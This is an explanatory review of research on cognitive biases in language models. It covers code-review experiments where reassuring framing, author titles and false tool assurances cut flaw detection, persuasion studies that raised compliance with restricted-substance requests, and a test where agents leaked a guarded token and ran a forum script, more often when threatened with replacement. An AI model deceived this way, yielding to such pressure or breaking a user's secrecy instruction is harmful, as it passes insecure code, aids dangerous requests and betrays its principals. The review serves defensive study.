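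However, the models did little reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of about 620 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a limit of 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 regardless of the limit. The models often didn't reason more when asked to. These results can't show what happens when a model reasons at length, and the study includes no model released in 2026.

Anchoring is the bias most likely to have survived. In the 2026 study, it averaged between 0.11 and 0.20 in each of the seven models and persisted even at the highest amounts of reasoning tested. Availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, may have nearly disappeared. It averaged −0.04 in the same study, which is not reliably different from zero, and o4-mini gave the biased answer to only 1.8% of Knipper and colleagues' availability questions. Reasoning may not explain this low rate,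 since GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, gave the biased answer to only 3.7%.

The 2026 study reports that models now lean the opposite way to people on several biases. Framing averaged −0.34, compared with 0.41 in Malberg and colleagues' survey. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, averaged −0.59, compared with 0.33. The study suggests that heavy preference training may have pushed models past neutrality.

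A sign error may also explain these results. Malberg and colleagues' formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, whereas the formula in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* does the reverse. The 2026 paper also states that it applied the collection's own values of k as specified. If nobody flipped the signs of those values to match, every bias that the collection scores with the simple formula would have the wrong sign in every model. Anchoring, the only one of the six biases that came out clearly positive, could still have the right sign if the collection scores it by closeness to the anchor and most of the anchors were high.

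The analysis code may correct for the order of subtraction, so this isn't proof of a mistake. Rescoring the released answers with the original formula would settle the question. Until someone does that, the claim that newer models have human biases in reverse deserves little weight. The comparison between reasoning and other models isn't affected, because it depends on the size of the scores, not their sign.

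### Biases that people lack

Models make some errors that people in the same experiment do not. Someone who thinks that acting is right in a moral dilemma will answer yes to "Should I act?" and no to "Should I refrain from acting?" Cheung and colleagues found that every model they tested except GPT-4o tended to answer no, so the phrasing could change the advice about the same action. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* adds that this yes–no bias appeared across different models and ways of prompting, but not in people's answers.

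A bias like this could matter outside moral philosophy. A code checker biased towards answering "no" would tend to fail a program when asked "Is this code safe?" and pass the same program when asked "Does this code have a flaw?" The direction of the bias is hard to predict, though. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) also lists a "yes response bias" among the biases that researchers have found only in models.

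Models can also favour an option because of its position or its label. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) found both effects in GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 when they asked the models to judge how similar things were. Telling a model that the order and the labels were random did not remove either effect. People show order effects too, but some of the order effects in models may come from the design of the network (see the section on training).

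Two biases were reversed in Malberg and colleagues' own results, where the order of subtraction is not in doubt. These were status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, and the disposition effect, investors' habit of selling winning shares too early and holding on to losing ones. On average, the models preferred change in both tests. An attacker who relied on a model to leave a setting alone might find that it tended to change it.

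### What a matching error leaves open

Models and people can make the same error for different reasons, so *CogBias* uses "cognitive bias" only for behaviour that resembles human bias. A better test of likeness is whether the same influences affect the error in both. The reasoning experiments apply this test to anchoring, which dual-process theory predicts should weaken with more deliberation. It did not weaken in the 2026 study, but this is only weak evidence that anchoring works differently in models, because the models deliberated so little.

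A shifted answer may not be an error. Dentella and colleagues point out that a doctor may describe a treatment in positive or negative terms because of how it compares with the alternatives, so the framing can carry information. The same objection applies to the anchoring test. A manager who hears "Do you intend to allocate more than 87%?" might reasonably infer that somebody considers a high figure plausible. A cleaner test would present the number as randomly drawn, so that it couldn't serve as a hint.

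Superficial changes in wording can change a test's result. Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined earlier work on models' moral preferences in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted the answers, and they conclude that the earlier findings do not hold up. Knipper and colleagues varied how much detail their prompts contained. Adding detail cut biased answers on availability from 27.8% to as little as 12.9%. But it raised biased answers on overattribution, which means explaining behaviour by someone's character when circumstances may be to blame, from 33.3% to as much as 47.7%. A single measure of a model's bias therefore depends partly on the prompt.

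Good studies deal with this by varying details that shouldn't matter. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of their tests, so that a preference for the first option would tend to cancel out. Researchers can do the same with labels and phrasing, then report the spread of the scores as well as their average. They also need enough different questions. The 2026 study made 12,350 calls to its models but had only five questions for each bias, and its statistical tests rightly use five as the sample size. It therefore describes most of its reversals as tentative, even though they appeared in all seven models.

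Memorization is harder to rule out. A test is contaminated if its questions, or discussions of them, were in the model's training text. Bini and colleagues closely followed the original wording of experiments that textbooks have described for decades. Textbooks on probability usually explain the correct answer, while textbooks on risky choices often report what most people choose. A model that had memorized both would look rational about beliefs and human about preferences, which is what Bini and colleagues found.

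Their other experiments found the same split between beliefs and preferences with material that a model is less likely to have seen, which makes memorization less likely as the whole explanation. In one, models forecast a series of numbers from a chart. Smaller models overestimated how much past values influenced later ones, as people do, while larger models were close to correct. In another, models decided how much to invest after seeing a share's price history, and larger models were influenced more than smaller ones by the visually striking features that influence people. Only six of the 12 models could read charts.

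New scenarios also help, but only until models are trained on them. Malberg and colleagues published their tests in 2024 and asked others not to train models on them. The 2026 study took its questions from that collection to test models released later, some of which may have been trained on those questions. A model may also recognize the familiar form of a reworded question.

A stronger check changes the numbers so that the familiar lesson gives the wrong answer. In the surgeon example, raising the second surgeon's success rate from 83% to 93% makes that surgeon the better choice. A model that compares the rates will switch to the second surgeon, while one that has only learned to distrust the positive framing will still choose the first.

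## Experiments on models that check code for security flaws

Code checking is a cleaner test of bias than most psychological questions, such as how a marketing manager should allocate a budget, because it has a correct answer. A program either contains a particular flaw or doesn't, regardless of the text around it. Researchers can therefore keep the code fixed, change only that text, and count how often the model's answer gets worse.

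The code in these experiments usually comes from public records of security fixes. Each fix provides two versions of a program, one from just before it and one from just after. A good checker flags the first and passes the second, so testing a model on both gives a detection rate and a false alarm rate.

The text surrounding the code is realistic too. To change a shared project, a programmer submits a pull request, which contains the new code, a title and a description of the change. The person who wrote the code usually writes the description. According to Shahriar and colleagues, the review tools PR-Agent and CodeRabbit pass the title and description to the model with the code.

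Models flag too much code even without a cue. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on a set of functions (short units of a program), about half of them flawed. False alarm rates ranged from 15% to 46%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each flagged about 69% of all the functions. The researchers were also promoting their own security model, which came out best, so their ranking calls for some caution. However, other studies also find over-flagging. When a model already flags nearly everything, an alarming cue can add few flags, while a reassuring cue can remove many.

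### How far the surrounding text moves verdicts

Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models on 435 pairs of C and C++ functions, 1,242 flawed Java functions, and 970 flawed Python functions. Besides the author's job title, they varied two cues. For framing, they added a sentence before the task about either the benefit of recognizing safe code, which keeps development running smoothly, or the harm of missing a flaw, which can lead to a breach. For anchoring, they told the model that an automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable. They also tested a second wording of each cue to check that the results didn't depend on one phrase.

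The table gives results for the first wording of each cue on the C and C++ code. Each figure is the detection rate with the alarming version minus the rate with the reassuring version, in percentage points. A positive figure means the model found fewer flaws with the reassuring version.

| Model | Halo (author's job) | Framing (benefit or cost) | Anchoring (earlier verdict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +12.6 | +36.3 | +9.2 |
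| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +19.8 | +25.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6 | +25.5 | +27.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +29.7 | −9.4 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | +13.6 | +28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 |

Across all models, languages and wordings, the average "susceptibility" was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for the halo effect. Susceptibility is the size of the gap between detection rates with reassuring and alarming cues, divided by the detection rate with a neutral prompt. It is not the share of verdicts that flipped. For example, if a model detects 60% of flaws with a neutral prompt, 50% with a reassuring cue and 70% with an alarming one, the gap is 20 points and the susceptibility is 20/60, or 33%. The same gap produces a higher susceptibility in a model with a lower neutral detection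 rate. The measure also ignores the gap's sign, so a gap in the reverse direction raises the average too.

Framing shifted detection in the same direction for all eight models. With the first wording, the sentence about smooth development lowered detection by an average of 25 points compared with the neutral prompt, while the sentence about a breach changed it by less than 1 point. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the warning adds little because models already associate security review with the danger of a breach, whereas smooth development gives them a new reason to pass the code.

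Some of this could be sensible. The reassuring sentence also mentions delays from false alarms, and a reviewer whose employer stresses those delays ought to flag a bit less. But a model may respond the same way when the sentence comes from the person who submitted the code, who should not set the reviewer's priorities.

Reassurance also accounted for most of the effect in the job-title test. For both Llama models, Mistral Small 3 and DeepSeek V3.1, naming the principal security engineer as the author lowered detection by 7 to 17 points from neutral, while naming the junior developer raised it by at most 7.

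The second wording of the halo cue described either a long-standing contributor known for making the software run faster or a newcomer whose earlier contribution had been rejected as inefficient. In the five open models (those released for others to run), the average gap was 24 points, compared with 18 for the job titles. That is close to the textbook halo effect, since a reviewer can infer little about the security of code from its author's skill at making software fast. This version had almost no effect on the three commercial models.

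Some kinds of flaw were easier to hide than others. A reviewer can spot some from a familiar pattern, such as code that releases the same piece of memory twice. Others require following a value through the program, for instance to see whether a divisor can be zero. The halo cue moved detection by an average of 17 points for flaws that require this reasoning and 9 points for those with a familiar pattern. Shahriar and colleagues think the harder cases leave a model closer to undecided, so a small push is enough to change its verdict.

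### Models that react in reverse

The negative figures in the table are hard to explain if models simply inherit anchoring from humans. A person who anchors should move towards an explicit verdict at least as much as towards a hint of one. But when GPT 5.2 was told that an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable, its detection rate was about 9 points lower than with a neutral prompt. The label "safe" made almost no difference. Mistral Small 3 also moved away from explicit verdicts, yet when the prompt said only that the code had passed or failed the project's routine checks, its results differed by 21.6 points in the direction the prompt suggested.

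Nobody knows why this happens, and Shahriar and colleagues list it among their open questions. The reversal in GPT 5.2's anchoring did persist when they repeated the tests three times on a smaller set.

The evidence for the reversed halo effects is weaker. On the C and C++ code, the job-title gaps for GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were indistinguishable from zero across repeated runs, and both gaps changed direction when the researchers set the temperature to zero. On the Java and Python code, though, both models found significantly more flaws in the security engineer's work. The effect may be real, but it is small in most of the tests.

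Claude's gap on C and C++ code was near zero, but its verdicts on some functions differed between the two authors. It passed 12 flawed functions only when the author was the senior engineer and 15 only when the author was the junior. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposite halo effects that nearly cancel. Ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern. Running one version of the prompt twice and counting the changed verdicts would show how many changes to expect from that variation alone.

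An attacker who doesn't know which model a project uses can't be sure that an impressive job title will help. Framing looks more dependable, since it didn't backfire with any model in the study.

### Willingness to flag and ability to discriminate

A model may detect fewer flaws because it has become worse at telling flawed code from sound code, or only because it has become less likely to flag any file, flawed or not. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that help separate these explanations. Six models each checked 247 files with known flaws and 250 patched files under five framings, making 14,910 queries in total. One framing was neutral. The others suggested weakly or strongly that the file had a flaw, or weakly or strongly that it didn't. The strongest reassurance said that the file was free of the specific type of flaw under study.

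The table compares the neutral prompt with the strongest reassurance. "Difference" is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points. A checker that flags files at random scores about zero, no matter how many it flags.

| Model | Detection, neutral | False alarms, neutral | Difference, neutral | Detection, "no flaw" | False alarms, "no flaw" | Difference, "no flaw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
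| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 0.4 | 3.6% | 2.0% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 2.7 | 79.4% | 66.4% | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 1.6 | 53.8% | 49.2% | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 0.0 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 1.7 | 75.5% | 54.9% | 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 7.7 | 88.8% | 71.2% | 17.6 |

The reassurance made GPT-4o-mini much less willing to flag files, whether flawed or patched. With the neutral prompt, it flagged 240 of the 247 flawed files (97.2%) and 96.8% of the patched ones. With the reassurance, it flagged 9 of the flawed files (3.6%) and 2.0% of the patched ones. The difference between the two rates was 0.4 percentage points with the neutral prompt and 1.6 with the reassurance. The reassurance can't have damaged the model's ability to tell flawed files from patched ones, because it could barely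 do so with the neutral prompt.

Shahriar and colleagues found the same pattern across their three cues and compare it to a volume knob. For each point a cue added to the detection rate, it added about one point to the false alarm rate (fitted slope 0.994, 95% interval 0.916 to 1.073). Throughout, only about half of the flagged C and C++ functions had the flaw, which is what random flagging would achieve on a set that is half flawed.

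The models' new reasons for flagging code were also often wrong. When the prompt named the security engineer as author, GPT 5.2 flagged nine flawed functions that it had passed both with the neutral prompt and with the prompt naming the junior developer. It correctly identified the flaw in two, was partly right about two more, and described a problem that wasn't there in the other five.

Cues moved the detection and false alarm rates together, but the test was very hard. The flawed and patched versions of a function are nearly identical, and in the files that Alexopoulos and colleagues used, the typical patch changed five lines. If a model can barely tell the versions apart, its two rates will move together whatever the cue does to it. On the functions that Dahiya and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 92% of the flaws with a false alarm rate of 43%, so models have some ability to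 tell flawed code from safe code elsewhere. Nobody has yet shown whether cues reduce that ability.

Opus 4.5 is the exception in the table. Its difference rose from 0.077 to 0.176, so a false statement appeared to make it a better reviewer. Part of this rise is an artefact of the measure. A checker that flags nearly every file has a difference near zero even if it could rank the files quite well. If it flags files less readily, the difference can reflect that ability.

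Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for this problem, corrects for the artefact. It treats the checker as giving each file a suspicion score and flagging every file above a threshold. If the scores of flawed and sound files follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′. For Opus 4.5, d′ is 0.54 with the neutral prompt and 0.66 with the reassurance, a rise that chance could easily produce with about 250 files of each kind. The model's threshold moved, but its ability to tell the two kinds apart probably didn't change much. Sonnet 4.5's d′ rises more, from 0.23 to 0.57, but the 0.23 depends on fewer than 20 files that the model didn't flag.

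Some of the flags counted as false alarms were correct. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked a sample of 240 flags on patched files by hand and found that a quarter pointed to a genuine flaw other than the one the patch had fixed. For Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%. If the sample is representative, Opus 4.5 raised a false alarm on about 37% of the patched files, not 88%, and the table understates how good it is. Some of the false alarms that disappeared under the reassurance may also have been real flaws that the model no longer reported.

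A model can also flag a flawed file for the wrong reason. With the neutral prompt, 54.0% of Opus 4.5's flags on flawed files named the real flaw, and with the reassurance 61.5% did. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates shows that Opus 4.5 found and correctly explained about 52% of the flaws with the neutral prompt and 55% with the reassurance. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures are 41% and 44%. On balance, then, these two models lost only flags that were wrong about the flaw when given the reassurance. GPT-4o-mini correctly explained just 8 of the 247 flaws under the reassurance. Even a flag with a bad explanation has some value, because it may lead someone to open the file.

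The models differed more when the wording was milder. A weak suggestion that the code was secure cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's detection rate from 68.4% to 14.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 97.2% to 74.1%, while the other four models' rates fell by less than 2 percentage points. Suggesting that a flaw was present had little effect on most models, which already flagged almost everything. Haiku, however, found fewer flaws after a weak suggestion that there might be some.

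Alexopoulos and colleagues call all of this the framing effect, but the strongest reassurance is a false claim from the person who sets the task, not just a different presentation of the same facts. Sycophancy or plain obedience to the user would explain the results about as well.

### When the text is a tool's report

Software companies often combine a language model with a static analysis tool, a program that examines code without running it. The tool lists suspicious places in the code, and the model judges them. The model could then show automation bias, which means trusting the tool's output too much.

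*Trusting the Tool* tests for this by comparing false notes from an analysis tool with true notes about the same operations in the same code. The study covers 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, 11 model set-ups from four vendors, and 16,572 audits. The researchers wrote their own analysis tool so that they would know whether each note was true. They then added false assurances that a flawed function contains a safety check it lacks, and false alarms that a patched function lacks a check it contains.

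A model can catch either kind of false note by reading the code. For example, one false assurance is that line 12 checks that a number isn't negative before the program uses it, when that line only ends the function and returns an error code.

The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of 83 flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. It missed ten flaws it had found with true notes and found one it had missed. False assurances also significantly lowered detection in four of seven models tested later, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy in any of the 11 set-ups, and sometimes they raised it. On patched functions, deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 67% with true notes to 79% with false alarms.

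The models' written answers suggest why. A claim that a check is missing gives the model something to look for, while a claim that it is present makes looking seem unnecessary. When given a false alarm, the models usually went to the line, found the check and called the note a false positive. They more often repeated a false assurance as fact and moved on. By a simple count of phrases expressing disagreement, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances.

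### Can a shift in willingness explain this?

*Trusting the Tool* argues that it can't, at least for specific claims about code. If notes only turned the volume knob, false alarms should push verdicts towards "vulnerable" about as much as false assurances push them towards "safe". The study measures the asymmetry as follows:

asymmetry = (increase in "safe" verdicts from false assurances) − (increase in "vulnerable" verdicts from false alarms)

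In the seven later models, false assurances increased "safe" verdicts by 0.11 on average, and false alarms reduced "vulnerable" verdicts by 0.06, both relative to true notes about the same operations. The difference between the two effects was 0.16 after rounding, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.24. It would have been roughly zero if both kinds of false note had simply strengthened the matching verdict equally. The researchers wrote down their prediction of this asymmetry before they ran those models, although no outside party recorded the date.

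When deepseek-chat got false alarms instead of true notes, its verdicts on eight patched functions changed from wrong to right, and none changed from right to wrong. The false alarms removed flags from these functions, which is hard to reconcile with a general increase in suspicion. Over-flagging does affect the size of the asymmetry, as the study acknowledges, because a model that already calls most functions vulnerable has little room to add flags. That limit can explain why false alarms didn't add flags, but not why they removed some.

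The two findings are compatible if general and specific cues have different effects. "An automated analysis marked this code vulnerable" doesn't identify a location, so it can only make a model more willing to report a flaw. "The check before line 12 is missing" directs the model to a place where it can check the claim against the code. On this reading, willingness explains the effect of general cues quite well, while specific claims also affect where the model searches. Neither study compared the two kinds of cue directly. *Trusting the Tool* also tested notes that wrongly called code safe only on flawed code, and notes that wrongly reported a flaw only on patched code, so the difference between detection and false-alarm rates can't be calculated for either kind of note.

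False assurances might be harder to catch than false alarms, because a model can refute an alarm by finding one check, but to refute an assurance it has to establish that a check is missing. To test this, the researchers asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could catch most of both when told to look. The gap was larger for whole functions. Across 57 pairs, the model refuted every false assurance in 36 of the flawed functions and every false alarm in 48 of the patched ones. Difficulty may explain some of the asymmetry, but the researchers ran this test on only one model.

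### How close this comes to human automation bias

The resemblance is close in one respect, since the models let assurances replace their own checking. Showing models every true note changed their accuracy by only about 2 points, which could be due to chance, so they were exposed to the tool's mistakes and gained little from its correct work.

The comparison with people is less clear for false alarms. Frequent false alarms often lead people to stop paying attention to an aid, which is called disuse. The models checked each alarm, which improved their results. But each audit was a new conversation, so a model had no chance to start ignoring the tool after repeated false alarms.

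The cause is also unclear. People save effort by accepting assurances, and models may have learned to accept them from human text. *Trusting the Tool* offers two other possibilities, that training for agreeableness makes models accept statements that shrink the task, and that a security prompt makes alarms stand out. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and no people audited the same functions for comparison.

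Not all models behave this way. The model qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms. False assurances did not lower its performance on the first set of functions, but they lowered it by 11 points on a later, unseen set. On the later set, deepseek-chat's performance fell by 6 points, which could be due to chance. The largest estimate, 19 points, is the highest of several based on 83 functions each, and the highest of such estimates tends to overstate the true effect. When the researchers pooled all the data for each of these two models, the loss was about 8 points for both. They chose that analysis after seeing the results, but 8 points is probably a better guide to the usual effect than 19.

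For a company that combines the two tools, a wrong guarantee is more dangerous than a wrong warning. A guarantee can be wrong even without an attacker, if the analysis tool has a bug or someone changed the code after the tool ran.

### Evidence that models resist

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that misleading comments in code had no statistically significant effect on how often models detected security flaws. The comments included, for example, a note that the company's security team had already audited the code and found no risk. The experiment used 100 flawed programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, eight versions of the comments and eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, for a total of 9,366 evaluations. Changes in detection ranged from a fall of 5% to a rise of 4%. Elaborate comments, with named reviewers or references to real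 security standards, were no more effective than simple ones.

This is evidence against the idea that any confident claim will fool a model. Thornton argues that the model can see the flaw in the code, so a comment would have to override what it sees. By contrast, in an experiment he cites, comments led models that write code to produce flawed programs about 76% of the time.

The null result has limits, though. Every program had a flaw, so the experiment can't measure a false alarm rate, and a model that flagged everything would have looked immune. Thornton wrote the programs himself and confirmed that ordinary analysis tools could detect each flaw. Such flaws probably have recognizable patterns, and detection of flaws with recognizable patterns changed least in the experiments by Shahriar and colleagues. The sample of 100 programs is also too small to rule out modest effects. If a comment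 hid five flaws and revealed none, the exact test that Thornton used would give p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The comments were also fixed in advance. *Trusting the Tool* cites a 2026 study called ALIBI in which attackers adapted their comments to the detector, and false claims of safety did get flawed code past it. Thornton's result therefore applies to an attacker who writes one comment without adapting it to the detector.

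Alexopoulos and colleagues found similar resistance in tools that software projects use. They took 33 known flaws that 20 open-source projects had already fixed, and put each one back in a private copy of the project. Claude Code or CodeRabbit then reviewed the change. Both tools could consult the rest of the project, including its history, which is far more than a model is given in a test on single functions. When the changes had only a bare description, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. CodeRabbit accepted the other three because of a bug in the tool.

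Blunt claims of authority or correctness barely helped the attacker. They improved the result in one of 264 tests, and the tool rejected that change in all five repeat reviews. Sometimes they backfired. Claude Code accepted one change with the bare description, but rejected it when the attacker claimed that the change added a protection it actually removed. In another review, it wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments". A halo cue that works when the prompt presents it as a plain fact can therefore look suspicious when it comes from the person seeking approval.

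Shahriar and colleagues report much larger effects in a simulated review tool, where they surrounded flawed code with reassuring project information. Llama 3.3 then passed 97% of the flawed functions it had caught when the prompt contained no project information, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 16%. These figures also include any effect of adding project information, reassuring or not, and verdicts that would have changed on a second run anyway. These other effects matter little for the 97% but could explain a good part of the 16%.

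Resisting a first attempt doesn't make a review tool secure. An attacker who could keep trying against a private copy of the tool eventually got 32 of the 33 flaws approved in tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues. They expect the resulting descriptions would make a human reviewer suspicious, but they didn't test this on people.

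## Experiments that persuade, pressure or mislead models

In the code-checking experiments, a misleading sentence changed a model's assessment of a program. Other researchers have tried to change what models do. They take a model trained to refuse a request, or an agent whose user told it to guard a secret or buy a particular item, and try flattery, a bargain or a confusing web page. Several of the successes have simpler explanations than an inherited human weakness, even though con artists, salespeople and web designers use the same methods on people. The main comparisons between agents and people have conflicting results.

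### Seven principles of influence

The psychologist Robert Cialdini's book *Influence* describes seven principles that make people more likely to grant a request. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested these principles on language models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (*PNAS*, 2026).

In an earlier pilot, reported in *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to insult the user, a harmless request that it often declines. To test authority, the user said that a world-famous AI developer had promised the model would help. In the control, the promise came from someone who knew nothing about AI. To test commitment, the user asked for a milder insult first and then for the real one. The researchers also asked the model how to make a restricted substance.

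The 2026 study used only that more serious kind of request, covering six regulated substances. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. For each of seven principles, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another language model rated each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two human raters (a correlation of about 0.73).

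Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. In the pilot of 28,000 conversations, it had risen from about 33% to 72%. The table gives the rates for each principle, but its 2025 columns cover only the request for an insult.

| Principle | What it relies on | 2026, control | 2026, persuasion | 2025, control | 2025, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts | 25% | 35% | 32% | 72% |
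| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier choice | 47% | 83% | 19% | 100% |
| Liking | Goodwill towards people who praise us | 19% | 26% | 28% | 50% |
| Reciprocity | Returning favours | 24% | 31% | 12% | 23% |
| Scarcity | Wanting what may soon run out | 54% | 63% | 13% | 85% |
| Social proof | Doing what others do | 57% | 76% | 90% | 96% |
| Unity | Favouring one's own group | 23% | 45% | 2% | 47% |

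In the 2026 study, all seven principles raised compliance in all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Commitment accounted for a third of the total increase, and the other six principles raised compliance by an average of about 12 percentage points.

Readers can't use the table to rank the principles by strength, as Meincke and colleagues warn. Scarcity added 72 points in the pilot and 9 in the later study, which used a different prompt, request and set of models.

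### How much of the rise is persuasion

The study is narrower than its 126,000 conversations suggest, because it tested each principle with a single pair of prompts. It measures very precisely how three models respond to seven pairs of wordings, but it is weaker evidence of how models would respond to, for example, a different appeal to authority. Still, the persuasive wording raised compliance in all seven pairs. If it were as likely to lower compliance as to raise it, that would happen by chance once in 128 tries.

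Judging by the published examples, the control prompt for commitment was just the request alone, and models complied with it 47% of the time. Several other controls put the same request in a short scene or added a remark to the model, and compliance fell to between 19% and 25%. Adding authority raised it to 35%, still below the rate for the bare request, as were the rates for liking, reciprocity and unity. An attacker who used any of those four prompts would therefore have done no better than one who just asked.

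The persuasive detail still raised compliance in the paired comparisons. But the controls differed from each other by up to 38 points, more than twice the average effect of persuasion. The ordinary wording of a request seems to matter at least as much as the persuasion principle behind it.

The researchers also chose requests that persuasion could plausibly affect. They ran a baseline test on many regulated substances and drew the six from those for which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This is good experimental practice, because a change is hard to detect when models always refuse or always comply. But it means that 51% is not the rate at which persuasion gets dangerous help in general.

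A rough calculation shows how much the effect of persuasion depends on how often models comply without it. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so the rise from 35.3% to 51.3% multiplies the odds of compliance by about 1.9. If persuasion multiplied the odds equally for a request that models grant 1% of the time, compliance would rise only to 1.9%. The commitment effect multiplies the odds by 5.5, which would turn 1% into about 5%. Even 5% would be a problem, because a determined attacker can ask many times. It is unknown whether the multipliers stay the same for requests that models resist more strongly.

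All three models are small, cheap members of their makers' families, and newer versions have since come out. Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more resistant than older ones but still not reliably so. The lack of reliable resistance is well supported, but the improvement over older models is harder to judge because the pilot's results came mostly from a milder request as well as an older model. Running the same three models with reasoning switched off would show how much reasoning helps. The models sometimes identified the tactic in their written reasoning. In the test of liking, one trace described the user as "trying to butter me up".

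### Commitment or imitation

The usual explanation of the commitment effect in people is that they want to be consistent. Someone who has agreed to put a small sign in the window, for example, finds it awkward to refuse a bigger one in the garden. A language model could show the same behaviour without wanting to be consistent, because it tends to continue the pattern of a conversation. If the assistant has just answered one question of a certain kind, it is likely to answer another, just as an essay that begins in French usually continues in French.

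The reciprocity test gives a hint about which explanation is right. In that test, the user supplied the answer to a related, easier question, and compliance was only 24% in the control. In the commitment test, the model had written the related answer itself, and compliance was 83%. The prompts differ in other ways, but having related material in the conversation is apparently not enough, and it seems to matter that the model wrote the earlier answer itself.

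Both explanations predict this, since a model should imitate its own side of the conversation more than the user's. Researchers could tell the two apart by showing the model a transcript in which a different assistant grants the easier request. Imitation should still have some effect there, but a tendency to stay consistent should not, because the model itself has not agreed to anything. A third possible explanation is that a harmless first question changes the model's estimate of who is asking, since it may make the user look like a student with an ordinary interest in the subject.

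### What "parahuman" claims

Meincke and colleagues call these responses "parahuman", meaning that models react to social pressure much as people do, despite lacking subjective experience and understanding. The researchers suggest that models learned the pattern from text in which people defer to experts and return favours, and that raters then rewarded polite, cooperative answers, but they say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. Their experiment can't test this explanation because it varied the prompts, not the training.

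The experiment also doesn't directly show that models respond as people do, because it compares them with decades of research on human persuasion, not with people who received the same requests. A chemist might well give a colleague's question more weight than a stranger's, but the models had only an unverified claim to go on. To show that models err as people do, an experiment would have to give both the same unverified claims.

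A user with no technical skill can make a model more likely to break a rule by changing the social details of a request. This matters for security whatever the explanation. Meincke and colleagues conclude that the weakness is "sociological, not technical". That goes further than their results, since a model's tendency to continue a pattern is technical even when a social cue triggers it.

### A forum that asks for a secret

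A chatbot that gives in to persuasion produces text it shouldn't, but an agent can also hand over a password or run a stranger's program. The technology company AE Studio tested this in an internal hackathon sponsored by the nonprofit AI Alignment Foundation. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, published in November 2026, nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token, which works like a password. They could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution. To get the solution, an agent first had to post its token and run an installation script from the forum.

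In 181 trials, agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. With an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. The agents had explicit instructions that the token was secret.

AE Studio attributes the difference to pressure from the swarm of agents, but the forum also offered a trade, so giving up the token could help an agent finish its task, whoever was asking. Neither TechRadar nor *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, says whether the ordinary forum also asked for the token. If it didn't, the comparison mainly shows that agents give away more secrets when someone asks for them. To isolate the effect of the crowd, the testers would need to compare the swarm with a single stranger offering the same trade.

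The forum's demands are also a form of prompt injection. What the test adds to the ordinary kind is a motive for obeying.

In some runs, the researchers told the agent that this was its last attempt and that another agent would replace it if it failed. With this threat, 34% of agents ran the script, compared with 19% without it. The agents may have inferred from the threat that finishing the task mattered a great deal, and they could respond to that without fearing replacement or caring about their own future. The threat also came from the people running the agent. An outside attacker usually can't speak with their authority, but a careless manager could write such a warning into the instructions and make the attacker's job easier.

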